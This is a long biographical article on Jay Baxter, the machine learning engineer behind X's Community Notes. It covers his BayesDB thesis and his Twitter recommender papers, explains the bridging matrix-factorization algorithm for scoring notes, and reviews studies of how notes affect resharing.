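# Jay Baxter: machine learning engineer behind X's Community Notes

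## Education and early machine learning work at MIT and Twitter

Jay Baxter is a machine learning engineer at X, the social network called Twitter until 2023. He joined the company from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014 and at first worked on recommender systems, which choose the posts and accounts each user sees. His speaker page for Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, lists his titles as founding machine learning lead of Community Notes and senior staff machine learning engineer.

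Community Notes is X's system for adding context to posts. Enrolled users, called contributors, write short notes on posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. An algorithm uses the ratings to give each note a status of Helpful, Not Helpful, or Needs More Ratings, and notes with Helpful status appear on the post for everyone to see. A simple majority is not enough, because the algorithm looks for agreement between people who have usually disagreed. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch and became Community Notes in November 2022.

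### BayesDB

Baxter earned a bachelor's degree at MIT in 2013 and a Master of Engineering in electrical engineering and computer science in 2014. Vikash Mansinghka, an MIT research scientist who works on probabilistic computing, supervised his master's thesis. Baxter also interned at Google, the data analysis company Palantir, and two smaller firms, Diffeo and Numenta.

The thesis was about BayesDB, software for people with questions about a table of data but little training in statistics. An ordinary database can only report what is in the table. With SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a hospital analyst can list every patient over 30 whose record mentions heart disease. She can't use SQL to find out which patients whose heart disease entry is blank probably have the disease, whether heart disease goes with weight, or which entries look like typing errors. Normally she would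 need a statistician to choose a model that suits the table, decide what to do about the blanks and check the fit.

In the thesis, *BayesDB*, Baxter (2014) defined the Bayesian Query Language (BQL) for such questions, described an implementation and measured its speed. He tried it on data from healthcare economics, surveys, web analytics and predictive policing. BQL looks like SQL with a few extra commands. It also follows SQL in hiding technical details from users, who don't need to know which statistical model produces the answer, just as SQL users don't need to know how the computer lays out the data on disk. An expert can replace the model without changing the queries.

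BayesDB was a team project, and parts of it predated Baxter's involvement. BayesDB's *FAQ* (2014) traces the underlying model, CrossCat, to work that Mansinghka and the psychologist Patrick Shafto had been publishing since 2006. Funding for BayesDB began in 2012, from the US defence research agency DARPA and from Google. Durusau's *BayesDB* (2013) noted the first alpha release on December 8, 2013. That month, Korte interviewed the team for *5 Q's for the Creators of BayesDB*, and Mansinghka, Shafto, Baxter, the graduate student Baxter Eaves and the engineer Dan Lovell answered jointly. Baxter is the sole author of the thesis and the third of five authors on a fuller paper that followed in 2015.

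CrossCat estimates the joint distribution of the table, meaning the probability of every possible combination of values in a row. A program can then fix some columns at known values and calculate the probabilities of the others, so a single model works for many questions.

*CrossCat* (Mansinghka, Shafto and colleagues, 2015), a paper Baxter did not co-write, describes a model that makes the estimate by grouping both the columns and the rows of the table. The model divides the columns into groups called views. It treats columns in different views as independent, but columns in the same view may carry information about each other. Within each view, it sorts the rows into categories, and within each category it gives each column a simple distribution, such as a bell curve for numbers or a set of frequencies for labels. For each view, the model averages the probabilities that the categories give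 to the row's values in that view, weighting each category by how common it is. It then multiplies these averages across views to get the probability of the whole row.

Their example is a table of animals and their properties. CrossCat put mainly anatomical and physiological columns into one view, which grouped the animals into mammals, birds, invertebrates, and a combined group of amphibians and reptiles. It put columns about habitat and behaviour into another view, which grouped the same animals into land predators, sea animals, flying animals, and other land animals. The remaining columns, which had no clear pattern, went into a separate view. A method that allowed only one grouping of the rows would have had to use either anatomy or habitat and treat the other as noise.

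Users don't have to specify the number of views or categories in CrossCat. Before the data is taken into account, a column joins an existing view with probability proportional to the number of columns already in it, and starts a new view with probability proportional to a parameter, α. Rows join categories by the same rule. The program starts from a random arrangement and repeatedly reassigns rows and columns, favouring arrangements that make the observed data more probable. Many arrangements usually fit about equally well, so BayesDB keeps a collection of them and averages their results.

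Mansinghka, Tibbetts and colleagues (2015), in *BayesDB*, the paper that Baxter co-wrote, show how this works for a missing value, using made-up hospital records. Three patients are 66, 44 and 31 years old. The table records heart disease for the 44-year-old and has a blank for the other two. After building 100 models of the table, the analyst types:

`INFER age, has_heart_disease FROM patients WHERE age > 30 WITH CONFIDENCE 0.8`

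For each blank, every model assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no". BayesDB averages these over the models and fills in the more probable value only if its average probability is at least 0.8. Here it fills in "yes" for the 66-year-old and leaves the 31-year-old's entry blank. A confidence level of 0 would fill every blank with the best available guess. According to the paper, many standard methods for missing data do the same.

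The paper also includes a test on real data, the Union of Concerned Scientists' database of about 1,000 satellites. The task is to infer who probably launched an unknown satellite, and for what purpose, given that it is in geosynchronous orbit and has a mass of 500 kilograms without fuel. An SQL search for geosynchronous satellites between 400 and 600 kilograms finds two, both Indian. Widening the range to between 300 and 700 kilograms gives 14, from many countries, with still no obvious answer. After about four minutes of analysis, BayesDB generated 1,000 hypothetical satellites that met the description. The most common kind, making up roughly a quarter of the total, was an American communications satellite. This answer is more useful than the two Indian matches, but the satellite in the question is imaginary, so nobody can check whether a quarter is about right.

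Mansinghka and colleagues also searched the same database for errors, and the results are easier to judge. A geosynchronous satellite orbits the Earth in about 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. They asked for the ten geosynchronous satellites whose recorded periods were least probable given everything else in their rows. Two had a period of 23.94, evidently entered in hours instead of minutes, and two more, at 142.08 and 14.36, seemed to have a misplaced decimal point. A check of the period column alone would have missed the 142.08, because many satellites in low orbits take around two hours. But three of the ten had periods of about 1,436 minutes, which is correct, so a person still has to check the results.

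In the paper's salary survey, the software initially found that pay did not depend on where people lived. Specialists thought this implausible, so the team used a command that forces the model to link pay with location. The option is sensible, but it limits the promise of good answers without expertise, and the paper acknowledges that users could build false beliefs into the model in the same way.

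The developers described the program as alpha-quality research software in the BayesDB FAQ, and had not shown that it worked in practice on tables much larger than a million cells. CrossCat is also awkward when one column is almost a fixed function of another, because it has to approximate the curve with many tiny clusters. The public code was last changed in April 2020, according to the *BayesDB* entry in the online catalogue Database of Databases. Mansinghka, Martin Rinard, Feras Saad and others later returned to the idea in *GenSQL*, which also extends SQL with a few commands for querying probabilistic models.

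### Keeping Twitter's models current

Baxter left Mansinghka's lab at MIT CSAIL in 2014 to become a data scientist at Twitter, according to the lab's *Former Members* list. He later became a lead in Cortex Applied Machine Learning Research, a group within Twitter's machine learning organisation, Cortex. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an *Asterisk* magazine interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, Baxter describes his earlier work at Twitter simply as recommender systems. Two papers describe that work in more detail.

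*Fighting Redundancy and Model Decay with Embeddings* (Shiebler, Belli et al., 2018) deals with models that go out of date. Baxter is the third of its five authors, followed by Hanchen Xiong and Abhishek Tayal. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user, a word or a tweet, learned from data so that similar things get similar lists. Two accounts that the same people like will get similar lists, even if no one has labelled either as being about football. Recommendation models can use these lists as inputs, or "features", instead of enormous tables that consist almost entirely of zeros.

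Language on Twitter changes quickly. The team found that fewer than half of one week's 5,000 most popular hashtags had been in the top 5,000 a month earlier. Words that stay in use can also change meaning. Retraining a recommendation model on new tweets does not fully solve this if the model still uses an old embedding, which may have no numbers for a new hashtag or may place an old word near the wrong words.

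Their solution was to retrain the embeddings on a schedule. For word embeddings, the pipeline gathers recent tweets, joins them into conversations, picks out common words and phrases, and lists pairs that occur near each other. Training then moves the embeddings of these pairs closer together and pushes those of randomly chosen pairs apart. The pipeline publishes the new embedding in a shared store, the Feature Registry, so that other teams can use it without building their own. It also runs standard tests each time, such as measuring how well user embeddings predict the topics users chose when they signed up.

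To represent users, the team relied partly on matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of who interacted with whom using a few learned numbers for each person. They took the million most-followed accounts among normal active users, recorded how often other users liked or retweeted them, and scaled the table so that the most popular accounts did not dominate. The learned numbers form an embedding for each user and each popular account, and multiplying a user's embedding by an account's approximates how much that user engages with that account.

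The embeddings helped more when Twitter knew less about a user. The team scored its models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For choosing tweets to email to existing users, adding user embeddings raised the average only from 0.9341 to 0.9345, though engineers had already tuned that model heavily. For suggesting accounts to people who had just signed up, the score rose from 0.815 to 0.835 with an embedding built from their browsers' visits to websites carrying Twitter content. New users have no likes or follows to draw on, so there was more room for improvement. The paper never compares fresh embeddings with stale ones in a recommender, so its case for constant retraining rests on the turnover in hashtags and words.

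Baxter's part in this is hard to identify. The acknowledgements credit Matt Miller and Anthony Sciola with designing and building the large-scale factorization embeddings, but do not specify how the five authors divided the rest of the work.

### Learning from tweets that nobody saw

His role is clearer in the other paper. *Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (2021) lists Alim Virani, Baxter and Dan Shiebler as the primary contributors among its ten authors.

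Twitter could not run its best ranking model on every tweet for every user, so a step that took less computation, called candidate generation, first narrowed all tweets to a few hundred. That step had relied on hand-written rules, such as proposing new tweets by authors the user had liked before. The team wanted to replace the rules with a learned model, and used a "two-tower" network, in which one half turns the user and the situation into an embedding and the other half does the same for each tweet. Twitter can compute the tweet embeddings ahead of time and, when someone opens the app, quickly look up the ones nearest to that user's.

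The obvious training data were tweets that Twitter had already shown, with those the user engaged with as positive examples and those the user ignored as negative ones. Because an existing recommender had picked all of these tweets, almost none were terrible. A model trained only on them would learn nothing about tweets in a language the user cannot read, but would have to search through millions of those during candidate generation.

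The team reproduced the effect with MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. They trained one model on all the data, then a second on only the examples that the first scored above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the second model did better on a test set filtered the same way but worse on the full test set, so someone looking only at the filtered test would have thought the model was improving.

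Twitter could not show people random tweets to collect better data because the experience would have been awful. The team drew random tweets from the available supply and assumed that the user would not want them, which is nearly always true. This taught the model to avoid absurd suggestions but made the task too easy, and the model became poor at telling an engaging tweet from a dull one on the right subject. The team therefore trained it on random tweets first, then made a single pass over tweets that users had seen and ignored, using a learning rate one tenth as large to preserve what it had learned in the first stage.

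| Negative examples used in training | ROC-AUC on tweets already shown | Users whose top suggestion was in another language | Change in favourites | Change in retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and ignored | 0.89 | 76% | not tried on users | not tried on users |
| Random | 0.54 | 34% | −5.5% | −12.5% |
| Random, then shown and ignored | 0.88 | 46% | +3.6% | +2.4% |

The language figures come from the text of the paper. Its table gives them as 0.76%, 0.34% and 0.46%, evidently by mistake. They were only a rough way to detect bad suggestions, since many people read tweets in several languages or set their language wrongly. Virani and colleagues describe the two-stage model as nearly equal to the random one on this measure, which seems generous for a rise from 34% to 46%. The live results are stronger evidence. The model that scored best on past data was too poor to put in front of users,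 while the two-stage model beat the production system by a statistically significant margin.

Those gains apply only to the home timeline slots that Twitter set aside for recommended tweets, and they measure whether people favourited or retweeted those tweets. On the page people reached from a notification, the team did not need the second stage. They raised engagement by 10.87% over the existing system using random negatives, with some refinements in how they sampled and compared them.

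## Building the algorithm that decides which notes are shown

### From mock-up to pilot

Keith Coleman, who ran Twitter's consumer product team, came up with the idea for Birdwatch. In an on-stage interview with him and Baxter, published by TED (2026), Coleman said he had followed the 2016 US election on Twitter and found it hard to tell what was true. By late 2019 the big platforms relied on their own review teams and professional fact-checkers, and he thought neither was solving the problem. Checks often took two to four days, reviewers could check perhaps ten posts or topics a day, and many people did not want a technology company to decide what was accurate. He handed over his team and began making prototypes. Wikipedia's volunteers worked quickly and on a huge scale, so crowdsourcing seemed worth trying, though Coleman thought Wikipedia had trouble with bias.

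The prototypes were pictures of tweets with notes attached. Coleman's team showed two designs to people across the political spectrum. One did so well that the team suspected a fluke, so they repeated the test with tweets about Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump, and it did well again. Then someone passed a link to the demo to NBC News. Collins (2020), in *Twitter is testing new ways to fight misinformation*, described its bright red and orange badges on "harmfully misleading" tweets. The demo may already have carried the name "Community Notes", according to TechRadar's *Twitter takes aggressive new steps to flag misinformation posted to the platform*. It also asked users to estimate, from 1 to 100, how likely others were to agree with them. Thorbecke and Lynn (2020), in *Twitter exploring ways to address misinformation before 2020 election*, reported that Twitter described the demo as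 a mock-up of one option. The team later replaced the orange warning with a calmer box that offers context from readers without a verdict.

The pilot opened on January 25, 2021, to 500 contributors. It soon had 1,000, and for a long time it stayed between 1,000 and 10,000. Most Twitter experiments began with 1% of users, or a couple of million people. Contributors had to be in the United States and have a verified phone number and a clean recent record. Their notes appeared only on a separate website, because nobody knew how good they would be. The team discussed putting a GIF of a dumpster fire at the top of the page to prepare visitors.

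### Who built it

Baxter and colleagues told *Asterisk* that the team had fewer than ten people at that point. Baxter said he was the original lead of its machine learning, voting and reward model work. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score how good something is, which fairly describes the algorithm that scores notes.

No public source gives the date he joined. *An inside look at X's Community Notes*, the Lenny's Newsletter page for a podcast episode with him and Coleman, calls him the founding machine learning engineer. He also remembers having no data at the start, so he was probably there by the time the pilot opened.

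The team worked as a "thermal project", Twitter's term for a small group exempt from the usual company procedures. Podcasts Distilled (2025) sets out the rules in a summary of that episode under the same title. One person drives the project, much as a founder would, and takes decisions to one senior executive outside the team. The members choose to join, work on nothing else, and don't have to write the formal objectives required of other teams. Coleman was the driver. Refound's *Keith Coleman & Jay Baxter*, a set of extracts from the episode, describes daily meetings and one very long shared document in place of project management software. Baxter valued the speed. Other teams had to serve every Twitter user, but he could release rough versions to a few thousand volunteers and quickly change whatever didn't work.

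Lucas Neumann designed the product. Emily Thai, a consultant from the University of Chicago's Center for Radical Innovation for Social Change, worked inside the team and helped run an advisory board of academics. Baxter worked with them on the form for rating notes. The form had to produce data that an algorithm could use and make people think before they voted, so raters are asked to give reasons, such as good sources or argumentative language.

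At first, notes showed their writers' names. Contributors did not want their names attached to a president's tweet, so the team rebuilt the system to make them anonymous. People were also more willing to cross party lines under a pseudonym, according to a remark in Lenny Distilled, another collection of quotations from the podcast. That made their ratings more useful to an algorithm that looks for agreement across camps.

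The fullest account of the algorithm is *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). Stefan Wojcik, Sophie Hilgard, Delia Mocanu, Stephen Ragain and Baxter worked in Cortex, Nick Judd and M.B. Fallin Hunzaker in Twitter Research, and Coleman in product. Baxter is the last of the eight authors listed and the corresponding author. The paper does not specify who did which part.

### From vote counting to bridging

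The pilot began with a supermajority rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". If most of a note's raters shared a political outlook, a high score might only mean that the note suited them. Outside researchers also pointed out early on that the rule was open to coordinated abuse. A group could organise to vote a note up, and because the code and data were public, it would know how many votes it needed.

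Baxter wanted something harder to manipulate, and the team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, the algorithm Google built to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page more weight when heavily weighted pages link to it. The same idea can give more weight to contributors whom trusted contributors rate well, so that a crowd of new accounts has little influence.

According to a summary by Podcasts Distilled, pilot data showed that the PageRank-like prototype amplified biases. The summary does not explain how, but a likely reason is that members of the larger camp endorse one another and so gain influence beyond their numbers. Baxter's own explanation in *Asterisk* is less specific. He says the team implemented a range of algorithms, compared them on many attributes, and found that the bridging algorithm did best.

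The machine learning engineers compared the algorithms in an internal "bake-off." Wojcik and colleagues describe what seem to be the same candidates, counting eight in the main text and six in the appendix. The candidates included a weighted average of ratings, a score based on the reputations of writers and raters, a test of cross-party support, a score built from the reasons people ticked on the form, and several versions of matrix factorization. Matrix factorization won, but none of these accounts names the engineer who proposed it.

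### How the model scores a note

Baxter knew matrix factorization from recommender systems, where his earlier team had used it to represent Twitter users. For Birdwatch, the table has a row for each rater and a column for each note. It holds a 1 for a helpful rating, a 0 for an unhelpful one, and blanks everywhere else. The model predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

`predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n`

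The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily people rate notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for lenient raters. The rater's factor, f_u, and the note's factor, f_n, represent viewpoint. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the support for the note that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

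The model has no information about anyone's politics and learns the factors entirely from how people have rated notes. In practice, negative factors correspond roughly to the American left and positive ones to the right, according to *Community Notes by X*, a walk-through of the algorithm on the forum LessWrong.

Birdwatch has to show everyone the same notes, so it ranks them by the note intercept alone, rather than by the whole prediction, which a recommender would use to show each person the notes they would like. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 gets Helpful status, one at −0.08 or below gets Not Helpful, and anything in between stays at Needs More Ratings.

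A simplified example, without the regularization described below, shows how this differs from counting votes. In this example, μ is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, and the raters form two groups with factors of +1 and −1.

Note A has 90 helpful ratings, all from the +1 camp, and 10 unhelpful ratings, all from the −1 camp. The model matches these ratings when 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 for the first camp and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the second, which gives a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.3. With 90% helpful ratings, Note A passes the 84% rule, but it does not appear because its intercept is below 0.40.

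Note B gets helpful ratings from 80% of each camp, so its average rating is 0.8 on both sides. Because the average doesn't differ by viewpoint, the note's factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Note B fails the 84% rule, but the bridging algorithm shows it.

The real model also penalizes large values, which is called regularization. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squares of the mean and intercepts and 0.03 times the squares of the factors. The fivefold difference matters most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose that everyone in the +1 camp who rates a third note finds it helpful, and nobody in the other camp has rated it. The note's intercept and factor then need to add up to 0.8. Any split would fit the ratings equally well, but the penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which makes the intercept only about 0.13.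 The note can't reach 0.40 until people from the other camp support it. The team knew that the penalties would hold back some good notes, but accepted this because it considered showing bad ones the greater risk.

The pilot had produced little data for fitting the model. After 45 weeks there were 15,368 notes, and half of them had four ratings or fewer. The team excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It also gave each rater and note a single factor, because adding a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073.

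The program then fits the model twice. After the first run it gives the notes provisional statuses and checks each rater against them, counting only ratings that were among a note's first five and came within 48 hours, before there was a published result to copy. The second run excludes raters who match the provisional status less than 66% of the time, as well as people whose own notes have mostly done badly. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. *Community Notes by X* objects that people must use a single rating both to give their honest opinion and to predict the consensus, and this does give a contributor with unusual but sound judgement a reason to follow the majority.

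The notes form a diamond when plotted by factor and intercept. Most lie towards one side or the other with middling intercepts, while the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts are near the centre. Baxter told *Asterisk* that the algorithm itself imposes the diamond, so the shape does not prove that partisan notes are worse. He said different regularization might produce a star or a curved shape, although most notes would still lack agreement across camps.

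### The 2022 tests

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Each respondent saw a tweet that a contributor had annotated. A control group saw only the tweet, a treatment group also saw the note, and both said whether they agreed with a summary of the tweet's main claim. A separate group saw the tweet and the note and said how helpful the note was. After a trial run in August 2021, the team surveyed 7,387 people that December to choose between algorithms, and 15,935 in April 2022 to evaluate the chosen one.

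| December 2021 survey | Notes chosen by the 84% rule | Notes chosen by matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in agreement with the tweet's claim | 22% | 41% |
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 71% (±3) | 75% (±6) |
| Independents who found the notes helpful | 41% (±5) | 51% (±9) |
| Republicans who found the notes helpful | 35% (±6) | 47% (±12) |

The gain was largest among independents and Republicans, who had liked the old selection least. But the margins of error are wide, and the team also used this survey to choose the algorithm, so some of the 41% may be due to chance. In April, with new notes, the reduction was 26%, which is the better estimate. It may be slightly low for the notes Twitter would have shown, because the April survey included notes with intercepts down to 0.3. The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Overall, 64%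 of people found the April notes helpful, including 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans.

The notes had no significant overall effect on whether people called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect some readers accepted the correction but felt the tweet still expressed a larger truth. They argue that agreement with a specific claim is the better measure, and it seems closer to what a factual note can change.

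The survey could not measure how well the algorithm keeps out false notes, because the team removed false notes beforehand to avoid misinforming people. In April, the team removed three of the 103 high-scoring notes for factual errors on matters of broad public interest.

The sharing experiment ran on Twitter from July 27 to September 27, 2022. During that time, 20% of US users could see notes with Helpful status under tweets, and the team compared them with a randomly assigned control group that could not. About 2.4 million people in the group with notes paused on at least one tweet with a note. Over three two-week periods, they liked these tweets 28% to 34% less often per view than the control group did, and retweeted them 28% to 30% less often. In the middle period, they retweeted on 0.30% of views, compared with 0.42% for the control group.

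Delays in Twitter's data put some people in the wrong group, which probably made the effect look smaller. The published margins of error are likely too narrow, since they were calculated as if every view were independent, even though the same people and tweets recur. Still, the drop is large and similar in all three periods. The experiment measured what people did when they saw a tweet, and outside researchers later studied how notes affect a tweet's total spread. Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States in early October 2022.

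### Accurate notes that one side rejects

Either side can keep an accurate note from appearing by withholding its support. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that in an extreme case the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics. The problem matters more where notes replace other checks. Elon Musk laid off much of the trust and safety staff after he bought Twitter in October 2022, and Meta ended its partnership with US fact-checkers in January 2025, as CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) recounts.

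Only about 8% of proposed notes are shown, according to Lenny's Newsletter. This figure doesn't measure how many good notes are left out, because many of those not shown are inaccurate, badly written or unnecessary.

Baxter replied to *Asterisk* that a note that fails to win agreement is of limited use, and that someone may still write a better one. Many arguments also involve details that people can check. People who disagree about a war can still agree that a video of a bombing is two years old. He even thinks the algorithm works better on polarizing topics. He told TED that someone will always be predisposed to reject such a note and will check its sources carefully before rating it helpful. The notes that are shown therefore tend to be accurate and neutral. This is plausible, but a hostile rater can also rate a note unhelpful without reading its sources, and Baxter offers no figures on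 how often either happens.

Coleman replied that most of the notes people see are about controversial subjects, including elections, immigration and abortion. He also questioned the value of an accurate note that readers consider unfair, because it might not inform them and could make them trust other notes less.

Counting the notes that are shown does not reveal how many accurate notes stay hidden. Coleman's point about notes that seem unfair is easier to test, and the December 2021 survey offers some evidence. Notes chosen by the 84% rule, which did not require agreement across camps, still reduced agreement with misleading tweets by 22% overall. Among Republicans, however, the estimated effect was close to zero, and seeing the note did not make them more likely to agree with it. The sample was too small to be confident about this, but the result fits Coleman's view that a note needs to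 seem fair to inform people. The survey also suggests that the bridging test has a drawback, because a note that fails it stays hidden from everyone, including the people it would have informed.

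## Running Community Notes in the X era

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, a few weeks after Birdwatch notes became visible across the United States. According to Poynter (2022), contributors wrote about 41 notes a day in the five days before the sale closed and 131 a day just after. By November 2, the public could see only 14% of the notes written under the new owner. One of them dealt with voting or elections, although the midterms were days away, and dozens were about Birdwatch itself.

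Musk praised the feature and renamed it Community Notes, after arguing in public about the name with Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive. Notes went worldwide that December. Musk was the third chief executive to oversee the project, after Dorsey and Parag Agrawal. He disbanded the election integrity team and cut about a third of the trust and safety staff, but kept Community Notes. CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) suggests that one attraction was its reliance on ordinary users, since Musk considered professional fact-checkers biased. Lenny Distilled credits Coleman and Baxter jointly with another explanation, that notes with support across political camps were also likely to appeal to leaders who disagreed with each other.

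Baxter stayed through all three. He was a senior staff machine learning engineer by November 2024, when he spoke to *Asterisk*. In February 2025, Lenny's Newsletter called him the project's machine learning lead when he and Coleman appeared on its podcast about building products. The public record doesn't show when he reached senior staff rank, or whether the takeover changed his duties.

### Public code and no override

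Neumann, the product designer, told *Asterisk* that the team had three "non-negotiables": the code is public, the data is public, and X has no button to promote or demote a note. The team can take down the whole system but not an individual note. Coleman allowed one exception, for notes that break the platform's own rules. He told TED that when he first explained this approach to a room of trust and safety staff, they asked whether he was serious and what would happen if there was a bad note. He thinks a bad note is a fault in the system, so the team should fix the system.

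These rules made the engineering harder. Anyone should be able to download the notes and ratings, run the code and get the same statuses that X shows. Companies don't usually build large online services so that a stranger can run them as a script on a downloaded table, as one of the two guests pointed out on Lenny's Podcast. (The published extract does not separate the speakers.)

Baxter told *Asterisk* about a second drawback. The team wanted the algorithm to run entirely on public data, so it ruled out the obvious way to find out which people normally disagree, which is to look at what they post, like and share. That left only contributors' ratings. Baxter had spent years building recommendation models from likes and follows, and now he couldn't use them. But he thinks ratings have an advantage. Because they determine which notes appear, contributors have a reason to rate according to their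 real views. However, the filter that drops raters who stray from the consensus gives contributors some reason to rate with the consensus instead.

Publishing the code also let people outside the company improve it. Baxter said the scoring program already included changes they had submitted, and that he would ultimately like the public to write the whole algorithm.

This openness appealed to people who work on cryptocurrencies, where users expect to check a system's rules for themselves. In *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that Community Notes might be the closest thing to crypto values in the mainstream, though it was not a crypto project. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* reported that Musk and Coleman both shared the essay. Baxter gave a ten-minute talk, subtitled "Scaling Public Epistemics",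 at Ethereum's Devcon conference on November 14, 2024, according to Devcon's *Community Notes* (2024). In the abstract, Baxter (2024) described the system as aiming to be "credibly neutral", meaning that people can see from its design that it favours nobody.

Musk himself put pressure on the no-override rule in February 2025. Contributors had added notes to posts claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a 4% approval rating, a claim Musk had repeated. CITP's *Fact-checking or Community Notes?* (2025) records his complaint on February 20 that governments and "legacy media" were increasingly gaming the system. He promised to fix it. CJR counted at least five of his posts from that week that had received a note. Only two of those notes were still showing when CJR's article came out.

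Notes often lose their status as new ratings arrive, so the disappearances are not evidence that anyone at X intervened. A sceptic could rerun the scoring to check. But the rule protects only individual notes. X can still change the algorithm or the conditions for becoming a contributor, and users speculated that Musk might do either. Public code makes such changes easier to notice but doesn't prevent them. At TED in April 2026, Coleman still maintained that the company had no way to change a note's status.

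### Getting notes out sooner

A note can be late because people take time to write and rate it, or because the program takes time to score it. In the pilot the whole process took days, which mattered little while notes appeared only on a separate website. Coleman told *Asterisk* in November 2024 that scoring used to run every three to five hours and would soon run every few minutes. Baxter said the team had done a lot to speed up the data pipelines, and that notes also came faster as more contributors joined. He told TED that by April 2026 a note could appear about 20 minutes after a new post, though it more often took hours.

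The team avoids the wait when a post reuses material that already has a helpful note. The best-rated writers can attach a note to an image or video instead of to one post. Once raters find the note helpful, X shows it on every post with a matching copy, including later ones. X also matches links. A post that presents an old bombing video as new may therefore get a note immediately if contributors have already addressed that video under another post. Coleman suspects that matching has stopped many false memes from spreading, but acknowledges this is hard to test.

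X sends a notification with the note to people who engaged with a post before the note appeared. In July 2026 Musk announced direct messages for the same purpose. *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026) described this as an attempt to make corrections harder to ignore. *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026) pointed out that the plan seemed to duplicate the existing notifications.

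*Asterisk* asked Baxter about research by Yuwei Chuai's group at the University of Luxembourg, which suggested that notes come too late to matter much. The interviewer said a tweet gets half of its views in the first 79 minutes. Baxter replied that this figure came from all tweets, most of which get little attention. He said viral posts, which are the ones likely to get notes, last many times longer.

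A later paper from the same group partly supports him. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, tracked reposts for 36 hours after each post. Posts that received a visible note took 6.25 hours on average to reach half of their reposts. That is nearly five times 79 minutes, although the two figures measure different things. But the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, so the typical note still came after most of the reposts.

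The data ended in June 2024, before scoring time fell to minutes. Baxter also objected that statistics based on the public data often leave out matched images and videos, which get notes fastest. The notes were already quicker than professional fact-checks. Coleman said the median note took about five hours in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023.

### What a note does to a post

Baxter told *Asterisk* that outside researchers had found notes reduced resharing by 50% to 61%, and gave TED a figure of about 50%. In a 2022 experiment, Twitter had randomly chosen who could see notes. Outside researchers could not do that, so they had to estimate how far each post would have spread without its note.

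| Study | Data | Comparison | Fall in reposts after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | About 285,000 notes | Difference-in-differences | Almost half |
| Chuai and colleagues | 237,677 posts, October 2022 to June 2024 | Difference-in-differences with matched posts | 62.0% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 40,078 posts, March to June 2023 | Synthetic controls | 46.1% |

The first row comes from *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024). A difference-in-differences study measures how much reposting changes when a note appears, then subtracts the change over the same period in posts without a visible note. This works if reposting in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To make parallel trends more likely, Chuai and colleagues paired each post that had a visible note with a similar one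 whose proposed notes never appeared, matching them on followers, topic, sentiment and other features. The paired posts showed no significant difference in trend in the hours before the note appeared.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of visible notes on 6,757 posts. They compared each post with a weighted average of several posts without visible notes, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the post's views, likes, replies and reposts until its note appeared. The difference after that point is their estimate of the note's effect. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

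Much of the difference between 46% and 62% comes from the months the studies covered. Chuai and colleagues' estimate rose from 24.5% for posts in the first month after the US launch to 70.5% for those at the end of the study. Their monthly figures for March to June 2023 were between 45.6% and 55.2%, close to what Slaughter and colleagues found for the same period. The 61% that Baxter quoted came from an earlier version of the Chuai paper, and the lower end of his range came from Renault's "almost half".

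All of these percentages leave out what happened before the note arrived. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that the average post in their study would have had 2,234 reposts without a note, compared with the 1,975 it had. The note prevented only 11.6% of reposts over the post's whole life because roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours prevented 24.9%, and those that took 47 hours or more prevented almost none. Timing probably also explains why Chuai's group reported a 61% reduction in one paper and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another, a discrepancy raised in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025).

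At TED, Baxter showed a graph of a post whose views climbed steeply until it got a note and then almost stopped, and he called it typical. He said X's recommendation algorithm does not demote posts with notes, so views slow because people choose to like and repost them less. Slaughter and colleagues found a much smaller effect, a 13.5% drop in views after the note. Most posts stop attracting new views anyway, so the flattening in a graph like Baxter's can't all be due to the note. However, the study's data was three years old by the time of his talk, and the effect may have grown.

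Authors also delete posts more often after a note appears on them. Renault and colleagues put the increase at 80%, while Chuai and colleagues reported that the odds of deletion rose by 103.4%. The two results are closer than they look, because the percentage increase in odds is larger than the percentage increase in probability. In the Chuai data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes and 9.8% of the others, so the deletion rate was 77% higher for posts with notes.

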